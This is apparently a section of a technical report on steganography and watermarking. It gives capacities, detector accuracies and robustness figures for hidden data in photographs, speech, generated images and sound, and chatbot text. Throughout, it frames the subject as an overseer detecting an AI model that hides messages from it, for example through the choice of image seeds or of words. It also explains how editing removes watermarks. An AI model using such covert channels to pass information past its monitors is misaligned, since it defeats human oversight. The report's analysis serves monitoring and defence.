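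How much a picture can hide depends on what it shows. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) ranks noisy, highly textured pictures as able to hide the most and pictures of a clear sky the least. In a clear sky, each pixel depends so much on the others that the whole picture behaves almost like a single element.

### How detectors work

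A detector has to examine a picture's noise and ignore what the picture shows. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) uses a common filter that predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. The filter adds half the value of each neighbour above, below, left and right, and subtracts a quarter of the value of each corner neighbour. The residual is the prediction minus the actual value. In an even grey patch with a brightness of 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100, so a pixel that the sender has raised to 101 has a residual of −1, which is easy to notice among zeros. In gravel, residuals of 10 or 20 are common, so a change of 1 is hard to notice.

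Older detectors calculated hand-designed statistics, such as how often certain residuals occur side by side, and passed them to a standard classifier. Neural networks later took over much of this work, according to *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025). They still often start with a filter that removes the picture's content, but they learn which patterns in the noise matter. SRNet (2018) learns the whole process from examples.

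*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared one hand-built detector with seven neural ones. The hidden content was either a whole picture or written instructions, and the cover images were photographs from ALASKA#2, a standard dataset. Guessing would give an F1 score of about 50%. For hidden pictures, the hand-built detector averaged 80%, while the two best networks scored above 99%. For hidden text, the scores were 58% and 97%.

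Hidden data can be easy to detect even in a picture that looks unchanged. One method in this test, DeepMIH, changed colour values by only 1.3 levels out of 255 on average, but the best detection network scored 99.9% against it. SRNet scored 45% against the same method, so an overseer can't assume that every well-known network will detect hidden data.

*On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) points out that a hidden picture is about as large as its cover image, whereas traditional payloads are much smaller. A hidden picture also tolerates errors, since the receiver only needs to recognise what it shows.

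Smaller payloads are much harder to detect. The table shows results for adaptive methods. The detection error is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, so random guessing gives an error of 50%.

| Hiding method | Bits per pixel | Detector | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 0.4 | M-CNet, trained on WOW | 7.6% |
| S-UNIWARD | 0.4 | M-CNet, trained on WOW | 14.8% |
| MiPOD | 0.4 | M-CNet, trained on WOW | 28.5% |
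| HILL | 0.4 | M-CNet, trained on WOW | 33.0% |
| S-UNIWARD | 0.32 | SID, trained on S-UNIWARD | 29% |
| S-UNIWARD | 0.225 | SID, trained on S-UNIWARD | 38% |

The first four rows come from *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021), which used the standard photograph collection BOSSbase. The network was trained only on messages hidden with WOW, which explains part of the increase in error for the other methods. The last two rows come from *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images* (Planolles, Chaumont and Comby, 2023), which used more varied photographs. For images of 512 × 512 pixels, reducing the payload by 30% raised the error from 29% to 38%.

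### Larger pictures

Planolles and colleagues also measured how the safe payload grows with the size of the picture. They cut squares of different sizes from the same photographs, choosing each square so that its mix of pixels where changes are easy or hard to detect matched that of the full picture. For each size, they then searched for the payload at which a neural detector was right about 77% of the time. The last column shows the payloads predicted from the smallest size by the square root law, with its logarithmic factor.

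| Picture size | Bits per pixel | Measured payload in bits | Predicted payload in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.40 | 26,200 | 26,200 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.32 | 84,000 | 59,000 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 0.29 | 303,000 | 131,000 |

A picture with 16 times as many pixels hid nearly 12 times as many bits, but the law predicts only five times as many. Vlasov's experiments, by contrast, fitted the law well. Planolles and colleagues suspect that real pictures violate the law's assumptions, for example because their pixels are not independent. The detector may also be part of the explanation, because the law describes one that uses all the evidence. A network that fails to combine weak evidence from a large area would make large pictures seem safer than they are.

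Theory suggests that detectors miss a lot of evidence. El-Arsh and colleagues calculated how much a sender can hide while keeping every possible detector's error above a chosen level. For 512 × 512 grey pixels and an error of 20%, their formula gives about 630 bits, even if all pixels are independent, which favours the sender. The network in the experiment had an error of 24% at 84,000 bits. The formula relies on a simplified model of pictures, and although it gives a payload that is certain to be safe under that model, larger payloads might also escape detection. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, so it would be unwise to assume that today's detection errors are permanent.

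### Photographs from an unfamiliar source

Detectors often fail on photographs processed differently from their training examples. Sharpening a picture tends to push the noise in neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, while removing noise makes neighbouring pixels more alike. A detector trained on one kind of noise can give false alarms on the other kind, or miss messages hidden in it.

Abecidan and colleagues tested this with photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. They hid one bit per non-zero coefficient, a very large payload. They trained each detector on 1,000 pairs of clean and altered pictures. The table shows detection errors for four sets of training pictures.

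| Training pictures | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same user | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Unprocessed photographs with matching JPEG settings | 38% | 33% | 46% |
| Mixture of eight processing styles | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| Photographs processed to imitate the user's | 8–10% | 9–12% | 25–28% |

For the last row, a small program used 500 of the user's pictures, without labels showing which had hidden messages, to learn a filter that gave other photographs similar noise. This greatly reduced the error, but for the Canon pictures it was still about 25 times as high as with matching examples. A difference in picture size alone can also cause errors. A network that Planolles and colleagues trained on 512 × 512 pictures flagged 29% of clean pictures at 256 × 256 and missed 31% of messages at 1024 × 1024.

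The problem is less serious for an overseer who runs the system that makes the pictures, because it can supply any number of clean examples. In *StegGNN* (2026), the detector SRNet needed only about 100 pairs of clean images and images with hidden messages to identify a new neural hiding method with more than 95% accuracy. But if the overseer suspects the model itself of hiding messages, examples with a known hidden message may not exist.

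### Recorded sound and speech

A sound sample is a number, like a pixel, so the same small changes can hide data in it. Compression is a greater threat here, because people rarely share uncompressed recordings. MP3 discards what listeners cannot easily hear, and an inaudible payload has to be in that same part of the signal. *WavInWav* (2025) describes a neural network that hides one speech recording in another. The hidden speech survives moderate MP3 compression but degrades when the rate falls below 64 kilobits per second, or when somebody adds noise or reduces the samples to eight bits.

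Internet calls use speech codecs, which compress a voice much more strongly than MP3. A codec describes each short stretch of sound partly by the index numbers of entries in a fixed codebook, instead of sending samples. A sender can divide the codebook so that similar entries stand for different payload bits, then pick the closest entry that stands for the right bit instead of the closest entry overall. The voice sounds almost the same, but some entries and sequences of entries become more or less common than usual.

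*Efficient Streaming Voice Steganalysis in Challenging Detection Scenarios* (2024) gives the accuracy of one neural detector against two methods for hiding data in coded speech. The embedding rate is the share of available hiding places that the sender uses.

| Embedding rate | Accuracy against CNV-QIM | Accuracy against PMS |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.0% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 91.8% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 88.7% |
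| 100% | 99.99% | 98.3% |

*Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (2025) reports 95.2% accuracy in detecting data hidden with CNV-QIM in ten-second samples at an embedding rate of 20%. The number of bits hidden at a given embedding rate depends on the codec. If a codec had 100 available places per second, each holding one bit, an embedding rate of 10% would hide 600 bits in a minute of speech.

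A detector would probably catch even a low rate of hidden data in a long call. Suppose it is 79% accurate on each segment of the call, and equally often wrong about clean and altered segments. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over eleven segments would be right 98.5% of the time. But segments with the same speaker and microphone are likely to cause similar errors, so the gain would be smaller. Measurements of how accurate these detectors are on unfamiliar microphones or languages are harder to find than measurements of image detectors on unfamiliar cameras.

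### Pictures generated from a message

An observer who finds the original of an altered photograph can compare the two, but a newly generated picture has no original. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the noise for a 512 × 512 pixel picture consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The payload can replace some of this randomness.

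In *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) hide one bit in each number of the random noise from which an image model starts. The bit sets the number's sign, negative for 0 and positive for 1, while its size remains random. Positive and negative numbers are equally common in ordinary noise, so a scrambled payload leaves the distribution unchanged. The model then generates a picture in the normal way. The receiver runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and reads the bits from the signs.

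This reverse process is imperfect even if the picture arrives unchanged. Li and colleagues improve it by adjusting the receiver's estimate until it reproduces the picture more closely. In the table, a lower JPEG quality means stronger compression. The last column shows an estimate of how many bits would remain after ideal error correction, assuming errors are independent and equally likely everywhere.

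| File | Correct bits, first estimate | Correct bits, after adjustment | Approximate usable bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, no loss | 92.9% | 98.5% | 14,600 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 13,100 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 87.8% | 92.7% | 10,200 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 84.2% | 88.2% | 7,800 |

About half the payload would survive heavy compression. Li and colleagues chose a payload of 0.0625 bits per pixel, which is small for an image method, to make it robust. They rely on the security proof and report no detector test.

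A proof holds only if its description of the noise is accurate, as a similar scheme shows. In 2024 Xiaoxiao Hu and colleagues published a method that writes the payload as 16,384 values of +1 or −1 and mixes them with a secret rotation. Each resulting number looks like ordinary noise, and detectors that examine the finished pictures find nothing. But Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025) found, in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, that the length of the noise (the square root of the sum of the squares) is always exactly 128 when it hides a message, whereas in ordinary noise it varies slightly around 128.

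An observer can estimate the starting noise just as the receiver does, and doesn't need the key to measure its length. The estimation errors blur the difference, so the test is very weak on one picture. Levecque and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from several pictures, each made in 20 or 50 steps. The table shows the detection error:

| Steps per picture | One picture | Ten pictures together | A hundred pictures together |
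|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

Using more steps to generate and reverse the pictures reduced the estimation errors and made detection easier. Levecque and colleagues then fixed the scheme by giving the noise a random length with the right distribution. The detection error returned to about 50%, and the receiver still read 97.5% of the bits correctly. Li and colleagues' method doesn't have this flaw because the size of each number is already random.

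The receiver may also need the prompt that produced the picture, though not in every scheme. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) treats this as a weakness of earlier diffusion methods, since the sender has to transmit the prompt too. For the Hu scheme, however, Levecque and colleagues found practically the same decoding accuracy with and without the prompt.

Ordinary websites can destroy messages hidden in images by compressing the files. Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, in *Assemblage* (2026), tested Pulsar, a fragile method of hiding messages in generated pictures, as a way around internet censorship. The messages survived uploading and downloading on six of eight platforms, including Reddit and Telegram, but not on Rednote and WeChat, which supplied only compressed copies. On some of the other platforms, the message survived in the original file but not in the smaller preview, which might be 30 kilobytes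 instead of 300. Each Pulsar picture carries hundreds of bytes, so even a short message can need several pictures.

### Generated sound and speech

Diffusion models for sound work the same way. In *PRoADS*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) hid 57,344 bits in each ten-second clip from EzAudio, a model that generates sounds from a written description. After MP3 compression to 64 kilobits per second, 0.15% or 0.24% of the bits were wrong, depending on how the model generated the clip. The compressed clip is about 640,000 bits, so the message is about 9% of the file's size. Generating a clip took 7 seconds and reading the message took 106.

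These results show robustness but not secrecy, because Yan, Li and colleagues report no detector test and their security argument relies on the proof for the Hu scheme. Their method also hides the payload as a rotated set of fixed values, so the length test may well work on it too. The test could work even better here than on images, because the receiver's estimate of the noise is much more accurate.

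Many speech generators produce sound as a sequence of tokens, much as a chatbot produces text, so the methods from the previous section can control the choice of tokens. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* describes its method as independent of the type of output, although its experiments use text.

*SparSamp* (2025) describes a particularly simple version. At each step, the sender and receiver share a random number between 0 and 1, which would normally decide the next token. To hide the bits 111 (7 in decimal), the sender adds 7/8 and drops the whole-number part. If the shared number is 0.575, the result is 0.450, and the model writes the token whose probability interval contains 0.450. The payloads 000 and 110 would have led to the same token, so the receiver has three candidates left. The next step spaces these candidates a third apart, and the next token may identify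 the right one. The shifted number is as random as the original, so the tokens keep their normal distribution.

The receiver of a sound file has to recover the tokens from the sound. This is harder than dividing written text into tokens, because the sound may have passed through another codec. In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-bit mark in speech rather than a message hidden in the choice of tokens. After the neural codec EnCodec compressed and rebuilt the speech, a detector recovered 78.8% of the bits correctly. Because the receiver can't tell which bits are wrong, that leaves roughly 8 usable bits out of 32. Training the mark to survive EnCodec raised the accuracy to up to 97.1%, or about 26 usable bits, but slightly reduced the sound quality.

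Fewer payload measurements exist for synthetic speech than for general sound effects, but the capacity of the wording is easy to estimate. A voice assistant speaking 150 words per minute produces about 200 tokens of text per minute. At the rates for list decoding in the previous section, the wording alone could hide between 130 and 320 bits per minute. This payload would survive any codec that leaves the words intelligible, as long as the receiver can reconstruct the exact text.

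### Pictures, sound and text on one scale

The table compares the capacity of hiding places per file and per everyday unit, counting a page as 500 words, or about 670 tokens. The figures hold under different conditions, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Hiding place | Measured by | Bits per file | Bits per everyday unit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered grey photograph | Planolles and colleagues | 84,000 in 512 × 512 pixels | 84,000 per picture | Detection error of 24%; no later compression |
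| Generated picture | Li and colleagues | 16,384 in 512 × 512 pixels | 16,384 per picture | 1.5% of bits wrong as PNG, 12% as JPEG at quality 50; no detector test |
| Generated sound effects | Yan, Li and colleagues | 57,344 in 10 seconds | 344,000 per minute | At most 0.24% of bits wrong after 64-kilobit MP3; no detector test |
| Chatbot prose | *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* | 540–1,280 in 800 tokens | 450–1,070 per page | No feasible test can detect it; no later editing |

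A message hidden in prose has to be much shorter if it must survive editing. *STEAD* (2026) reports 84 bits per 1,000 tokens (56 per page) for a method that tolerates some changed, added or missing words, and 14 (9 per page) for an earlier method. The newer method used a model with more than twice the entropy per token, which probably accounts for part of its advantage.

By these figures, one generated picture can hide as much data as 15 to 36 pages of chatbot prose can, and a minute of generated sound can hide as much as several hundred pages can. This is mainly because image and audio files are much larger than text files. A page of text takes up about 24,000 bits in the usual encoding, and the hidden data is 2% to 4.5% of that. For the generated picture, the hidden data is only 0.26% of the uncompressed pixel data.

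Pictures can also carry text directly. In *S2LM*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to hide messages of up to about 500 words in a single 256 × 256 pixel picture. In their test with long texts, the best version got about 8% of the words wrong. As with Calgacus, a predictable message needs fewer bits. At 3.7 bits per token, a page shrinks from 24,000 bits to roughly 2,500.

The figures for generated media assume that the sender controls the starting noise or the choice of tokens. A chatbot that asks a separate program for a picture usually has much less control. It writes the prompt, and it may be able to choose the seed, a short number from which the program computes all of its noise. With a 32-bit seed, each prompt can produce at most 2³² different pictures, so the choice of seed can hide at most 32 bits instead of 16,384. An overseer who runs the image program can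 remove those 32 bits by choosing the seed. If the overseer also records the seed, they can check the picture by generating it again, as with text.

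## Watermarks: hidden bits that must survive editing

AI companies also hide messages, called watermarks, in their own systems' output. Some watermarks only show that a particular company's model produced a text or picture, while others carry data such as a user number. People crop, compress and reword what they download, and a useful watermark has to survive those changes. Research on watermarks is therefore the best source of figures on how much hidden information can survive editing.

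These figures don't transfer directly to an AI system that hides messages from its overseers. A company that marks its own output controls the sampling, picks the key and supplies the detector, while a system acting alone might do none of these. The company also often doesn't need much secrecy. A statistical test could find many watermarks without the key, because their designers only wanted to avoid visible damage. But robustness to editing uses up capacity, and a sender who expects no edits can do without it. A covert sender might therefore hide more or fewer bits than a watermark does, depending on the setting.

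### Counting pictures that look alike

*We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) derives limits for images by counting the permitted versions of a picture. Each message needs its own version, so a picture with N permitted versions can carry log₂ N bits. If every possible picture were permitted, a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 196,608 colour values of 8 bits each, could carry 1.57 million bits.

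A marked picture also has to look like the original. Petrov and colleagues measure the difference by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀ (255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change in a colour value. A higher PSNR means less distortion. Good watermarks usually stay above 40 decibels, and 42 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255.

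Each picture corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. The permitted versions are the whole-number points inside a ball around the original, and their number is close to the ball's volume. Choosing one of these versions can therefore encode about log₂(4.13σ) bits per colour value, where σ is the typical change. At 42 decibels, σ is 2.03, which gives 3.06 bits per value, or about 602,000 bits for the whole picture.

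That count is for a plain mid-grey picture, where every value can move up or down. In the worst case, every value is already at 0 or 255 and can move only one way, which lowers the count by at most one bit per value. A receiver without the original could also confuse a marked version of one picture with a marked version of another. Petrov and colleagues subtract 10,240 bits to avoid this, because a neural compressor can closely approximate any picture of this size with 1,024 ten-bit codes.

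Editing reduces the count further, since two versions that differ before a crop may be identical after it and can then stand for only one message. Petrov and colleagues studied edits in which each new colour value is a weighted sum of old ones, rounded to a whole number. Rotation and cropping fit this description, and they built a simplified version of JPEG that fits it too. A heuristic estimate, which follows how much the edit shrinks the ball in each direction, leaves nearly 100,000 bits even after the harshest crop they tried. They also calculated a deliberately pessimistic lower bound on the capacity at 42 decibels:

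| Edit | Pessimistic capacity in bits, 256 × 256 pixels |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 602,353 |
| Simplified JPEG, quality 10 | 26,757 |
| Crop and rescale, 25% | 20,958 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 14,676 |
| Crop and rescale, 50% | 3,013 |
| Crop and rescale, 75% (the harshest) | 904 |

Each row accounts for only one kind of edit. The calculation was too demanding at full size, so it was done for 16 × 16 pixels and the result was scaled up.

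All of these numbers concern what people can see. Planolles and colleagues' detector was already much better than chance at identifying grey photographs of this size that hid 26,200 bits, so several hundred thousand bits would be easy to detect.

### The grey-image test

Robust watermarks at the time carried about 100 to 200 bits, far below most of the pessimistic bounds. Those bounds may have been unrealistic, or varied photographs, stricter measures of visual quality and combinations of edits may have used up the missing capacity, or the watermarking models may not have been very good.

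To find out, Petrov and colleagues took Video Seal, a leading model from Meta with a 256-bit open version, and made its task as easy as they could. They retrained it to mark a single solid grey picture, with no edits and no quality requirement except small changes to the colour values. They then compared it with much simpler methods:

| Method | Payload in bits | PSNR in decibels | Correct bits |
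|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 512 | 51.5 | 100% |
| Video Seal | 1,024 | 40.1 | 89.6% |
| Linear model | 2,048 | 40.4 | 100% |
| Video Seal on 64 small tiles | 32,768 | 41.7 | 100% |
| Handcrafted method | 456,509 | 42.0 | 100% |

If one bit in ten of Video Seal's 1,024-bit message is wrong and the receiver doesn't know which, even ideal error correction leaves about 530 usable bits, hardly more than the 512-bit version delivered. The linear model, with only one layer for writing the message and one for reading it, carried 2,048 bits after far less training.

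The tiling result explains some of the lost capacity. Video Seal can put 512 bits into a picture of only 32 × 32 pixels, and 64 such pictures fit into one of 256 × 256 pixels. The full-size model evidently gained almost no capacity from having 64 times as many pixels.

The handcrafted method needs no training. It changes each colour value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so each value carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and 196,608 values carry 456,509 bits. That total is about three quarters of the theoretical limit for a grey picture at that quality.

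The test is convincing evidence that Video Seal's design wastes capacity and that the bound without edits is realistic. It is weaker evidence about robust watermarks, because changes of one or two levels would be unlikely to survive ordinary compression. Petrov and colleagues therefore trained Chunky Seal, a much larger version of Video Seal, on real photographs with the usual edits. It carries 1,024 bits, four times as many as Video Seal, with similar image quality. Averaged over the edits in their tests, 99.15% of its bits were correct, against 99.31% for Video Seal. Ideal error correction would leave roughly 950 usable bits for Chunky Seal and 240 for Video Seal.

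The part of the model that writes the mark is about 90 times as large as Video Seal's, and the part that reads it is about 23 times as large, which makes the model slow and hard to run on a phone. Its capacity of 1,024 bits is still far below the 20,000 or so that the pessimistic bound allows for mild crops or JPEG. For the harshest crop, the pessimistic bound is only 904 bits, so any claim of large unused capacity there depends on the heuristic estimate.

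Generated pictures give some independent support for the view that more bits can survive. In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 7,800 usable bits remained in a 512 × 512 picture after heavy JPEG compression, or about 1,950 per 256 × 256 pixels. But their method works by choosing the picture's starting noise, so it can't mark an existing photograph.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark usually replaces the random numbers in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few words. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, does this with a tournament. In a one-round version, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution. It uses the key and the preceding words to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, then picks the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

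Anyone with the key can recompute the scores. In unmarked text, about half the tokens have a score of 1. In marked text, the share rises to 62.5% if the model is evenly split between two words at every step. With a 95/5 split it is 52.4%, because the two candidates drawn are nearly always the same word. When the model is certain of the next word, the share is 50%, so the watermark has no effect.

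A weak signal is easier to detect in a longer text. If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 200 positions, a marked text would average 125 ones and an unmarked text 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A threshold that falsely flags 1% of unmarked texts would detect about 89% of marked ones. If the probabilities were split 95/5 instead, the same threshold would detect only about 5%. The real method uses many rounds, which strengthens the signal, but it depends on entropy in the same way.

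Tournaments of this kind are distortion-free, meaning that each token keeps its normal probability when averaged over all possible keys. Older "red-green" watermarks raise the probability of a secret set of tokens. This leaves a stronger mark in low-entropy text but pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have produced.

### A 64-bit mark in 300 tokens

A watermark that carries a message needs more entropy than one that can only be detected as present or absent. Haiyun He and colleagues showed in 2025 that, if no distortion is allowed, the highest rate at which long texts can reliably carry a message equals the entropy of the model's output. This is also the limit for perfectly secure steganography. Allowing some distortion raises the watermark's maximum rate.

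Suppose an operator wants to put a 64-bit mark, perhaps a user number and a time, into 300 tokens without distortion. At 1 bit of entropy per token, the text has 300 bits, and the mark would use about a fifth of them. At 0.1 bits per token, which is typical of the more predictable code in the earlier measurements, the text has only 30 bits. That allows about a billion (2³⁰) typical versions of the text, far too few for each of the 2⁶⁴ possible marks to have its own. At that rate, the text would have to be at least 640 tokens long.

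A yes-or-no mark needs much less, but still more than zero. Suppose the detector may wrongly flag a given human text under at most 1% of possible keys. If a model gives some exact answer 5% of the time, a distortion-free mark will produce that answer under 5% of keys. A detector that recognised the answer under all of those keys would also flag identical human text under 5% of keys, which exceeds the 1% limit. So a text can be reliably marked only if the model had at most a 1% chance of writing it, which means at least log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of surprise. A one-word answer to a factual question normally has less than that.

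The entropy ceiling assumes that the receiver knows the model's probabilities, as Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArcMark*. A watermark detector usually has only the text and the key. It would also need the model and the prompt to reconstruct the probabilities, and people who find a suspicious text online don't have the prompt.

A language with three tokens shows how much information is lost when the receiver doesn't know which tokens the model was choosing between. At each step, the model is evenly split between two of the three, and every pair is equally common. The sender writes the lower-numbered candidate to hide a 0 and the higher-numbered one to hide a 1. Token 1 therefore always means 0 and token 3 always means 1, but token 2 could mean either. Each token appears a third of the time, so the receiver recovers an average of 2/3 of a bit per token, although each choice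 has a full bit of entropy.

Gilani and colleagues prove that no distortion-free method can do better in this case. As the vocabulary grows, the capacity falls to about 0.279 bits per token. Even with a fair choice at every step, 300 tokens would then carry at most 84 bits, and the 64-bit mark would only just fit. If only one token in ten offered such a choice, the limit would be about 8 bits. The proof assumes that every pair of tokens is equally likely regardless of what came before. In real texts, the receiver can often guess from the context which words were plausible, and so should be able to recover somewhat more.

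The ArcMark method arranges the vocabulary around a circle in a secret order that changes at every step. The message and the key determine a target point on the circle. The software then favours tokens near the target, balancing its choices so that each token keeps its normal probability on average. For every possible message, the receiver adds up the distances between the written tokens and the targets that message would have produced, then picks the message with the smallest total. No token stands for a particular bit, so changing a word slightly weakens the evidence without erasing part of the message.

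Gilani and colleagues tested payloads of 1 to 4 bytes (8 to 32 bits) in texts of up to 300 tokens from Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted a message as correct only if every bit was right. By this strict standard, a method that gets each bit right 99% of the time would recover only 72% of 32-bit messages, assuming independent errors. ArcMark recovered more messages than BiMark, the main distortion-free alternative, and its lead grew with payload size. Even after software had translated about 30% of the sentences into French and back, ArcMark with 3-byte payloads did better than BiMark did on unedited text.

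ArcMark uses only a small part of the available entropy. Unmarked text from Qwen3-8B had an average perplexity of 3.9 at 300 tokens, or roughly 2 bits per token and 600 bits in total. A 4-byte payload is about 5% of that, whereas list decoding uses 99%, largely because list decoding is designed for a receiver who has the same model and prompt and gets the text unchanged.

Larger payloads are also harder to decode. A receiver who compares every possible message must check 4.3 billion for a 4-byte payload and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for an 8-byte one. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a method that avoids this search by making every token carry evidence about every bit of the payload. While generating text, the software tracks which bits have little support so far and gives them more weight in later token choices. With payloads of up to 64 bits, the method recovered whole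 messages more often than eight alternatives and withstood edits better. It also gives a confidence score for each bit, which is useful when a damaged text preserves only part of a user number.

### Marks that nobody can find without the key

A distortion-free watermark can still be detectable. In the ArcMark experiments, the random numbers depend on the key and the three preceding tokens, so with a given key, the same three tokens always lead to the same numbers. Someone who asked a chatbot the same question a hundred times might notice that the openings of its answers varied less than they would without a watermark.

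Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a stricter standard in 2023. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even by asking many questions of their choice. This is essentially the warden's game from the first section, with a mark in place of a secret message. Their scheme lets the model write normally until the text is unpredictable enough that the same opening will almost certainly never occur again. It then uses that opening and the key to compute the random numbers for the rest of the text. Because these numbers practically never repeat, an outsider has no pattern to find.

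The scheme needs text with enough entropy, and changing one word in the opening destroys the numbers for everything that follows. In 2024, Christ and Gunn addressed this fragility with pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

In a simplified version, the key specifies many small groups of positions, say five each, and every codeword has an even number of 1s in each group. Finding the groups without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The codeword's bits guide the choice of tokens. Where one token is nearly certain, the text can't follow the codeword, and the receiver treats any mismatch as an error.

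If errors and edits flip 10% of the bits, about 66% of groups still have an even number of 1s, compared with 50% in random text. Over 1,000 independent groups, the receiver would find about 664 even ones instead of 500, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 50. If they flip 40% of the bits, the share falls to 50.016%, and the receiver would need about 90 million groups to be reasonably sure the text is watermarked.

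A code that uses q different symbols can't guarantee that a message will survive changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of them. Replacing every symbol with a random one changes that fraction on average, because one replacement in q happens to match the original, and it leaves nothing of the message. The limit is half of the symbols if they are bits, and three quarters if there are four kinds of symbol. A thorough paraphrase can easily change more than half of the tokens, so an overseer who rewrites the output can remove even a watermark with a proof of security.

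These results also apply to covert messages, because an undetectable watermark that carries a payload is steganography. They show that a message can be undetectable and still survive some editing, provided the text is long enough and leaves the model enough choice.

### Marks in sound

Audio watermarks typically carry tens of bits per second. WavMark, which Guangyu Chen and colleagues published in 2023, hides up to 32 bits in one second of audio. At that rate, a minute of audio holds 1,920 bits.

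The generated sound effects in Yan, Li and colleagues' experiments carried about 5,700 bits per second after MP3 compression, nearly 180 times as much as WavMark. Their method chooses the noise from which the clip is generated, whereas WavMark has to add its bits to a finished recording without audible damage. Petrov and colleagues' counting argument covers only images and leaves the limits for audio open, so it is hard to say whether audio watermarks waste as much capacity as Video Seal does.

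### Watermarks in use in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required AI providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. According to the legal news site WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on June 10 that explains how companies can comply. One part sets requirements for providers of AI systems, and the other asks people who use those systems to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text about matters of public interest. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

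Many companies attach a signed note to images and other files in the C2PA format, an open standard that cameras and photo editors also use. The note isn't hidden, and it can hold far more detail than a watermark. But it is easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploading a file, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove the note, so it also puts a SynthID watermark in the pixels of its images. Copied and pasted text has no file to hold a note, so its mark has to be in the choice of words.

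Google has marked text from its Gemini apps with SynthID-Text since 2024, and tested the method on nearly twenty million live responses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same method for Claude. Anthropic's later help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, says the marks apply worldwide and in all the company's products, including the programming tool Claude Code. Some older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings, which is unsurprising because the method works through sampling.

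Anthropic says that code generally contains less of the mark than other text, because the mark can't affect the choice of a token where only one would work. Comments and arbitrary choices of terms can still carry it. The signal is also weak in short passages and factual statements, which leave few choices of words, and in proofread text, where Claude chooses only the few words it corrects. A translation by Claude carries the full mark. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will. Anthropic gives no detection rates for any of these cases.

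OpenAI published some rates when it announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. It said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, in the EU over the following weeks, and let API customers anywhere switch the mark on. Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026) describes the mark as covering code too. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

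*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises results in which the detector, with a target of 1% false alarms, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics and other content with less freedom in the choice of words. They would presumably be lower for code too.

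One likely reason for the steep drop to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words is that each changed word also disturbs the marks on the words after it. If every random number depends on the three preceding tokens, a mark is intact only where four tokens in a row are unchanged. After random changes to 25% of tokens, 0.75⁴ = 32% of positions would still have intact marks. In the one-round tournament with even choices, detection in 200 tokens would fall from 89% to about 11%. The details of textGrain differ, but edits would have the same kind of effect on any mark that takes its random numbers from neighbouring words.

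textGrain's watermark is harder to detect partly by design. It groups the vocabulary as red-green marks do, but preserves the model's probabilities. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that it also has an "entropy budget", which sets how much of the randomness in sampling the mark may use. At each step, the software picks at random from several sets of key-dependent numbers. The same context can then lead to different words, which reduces repetition but gives the detector a weaker pattern to look for.

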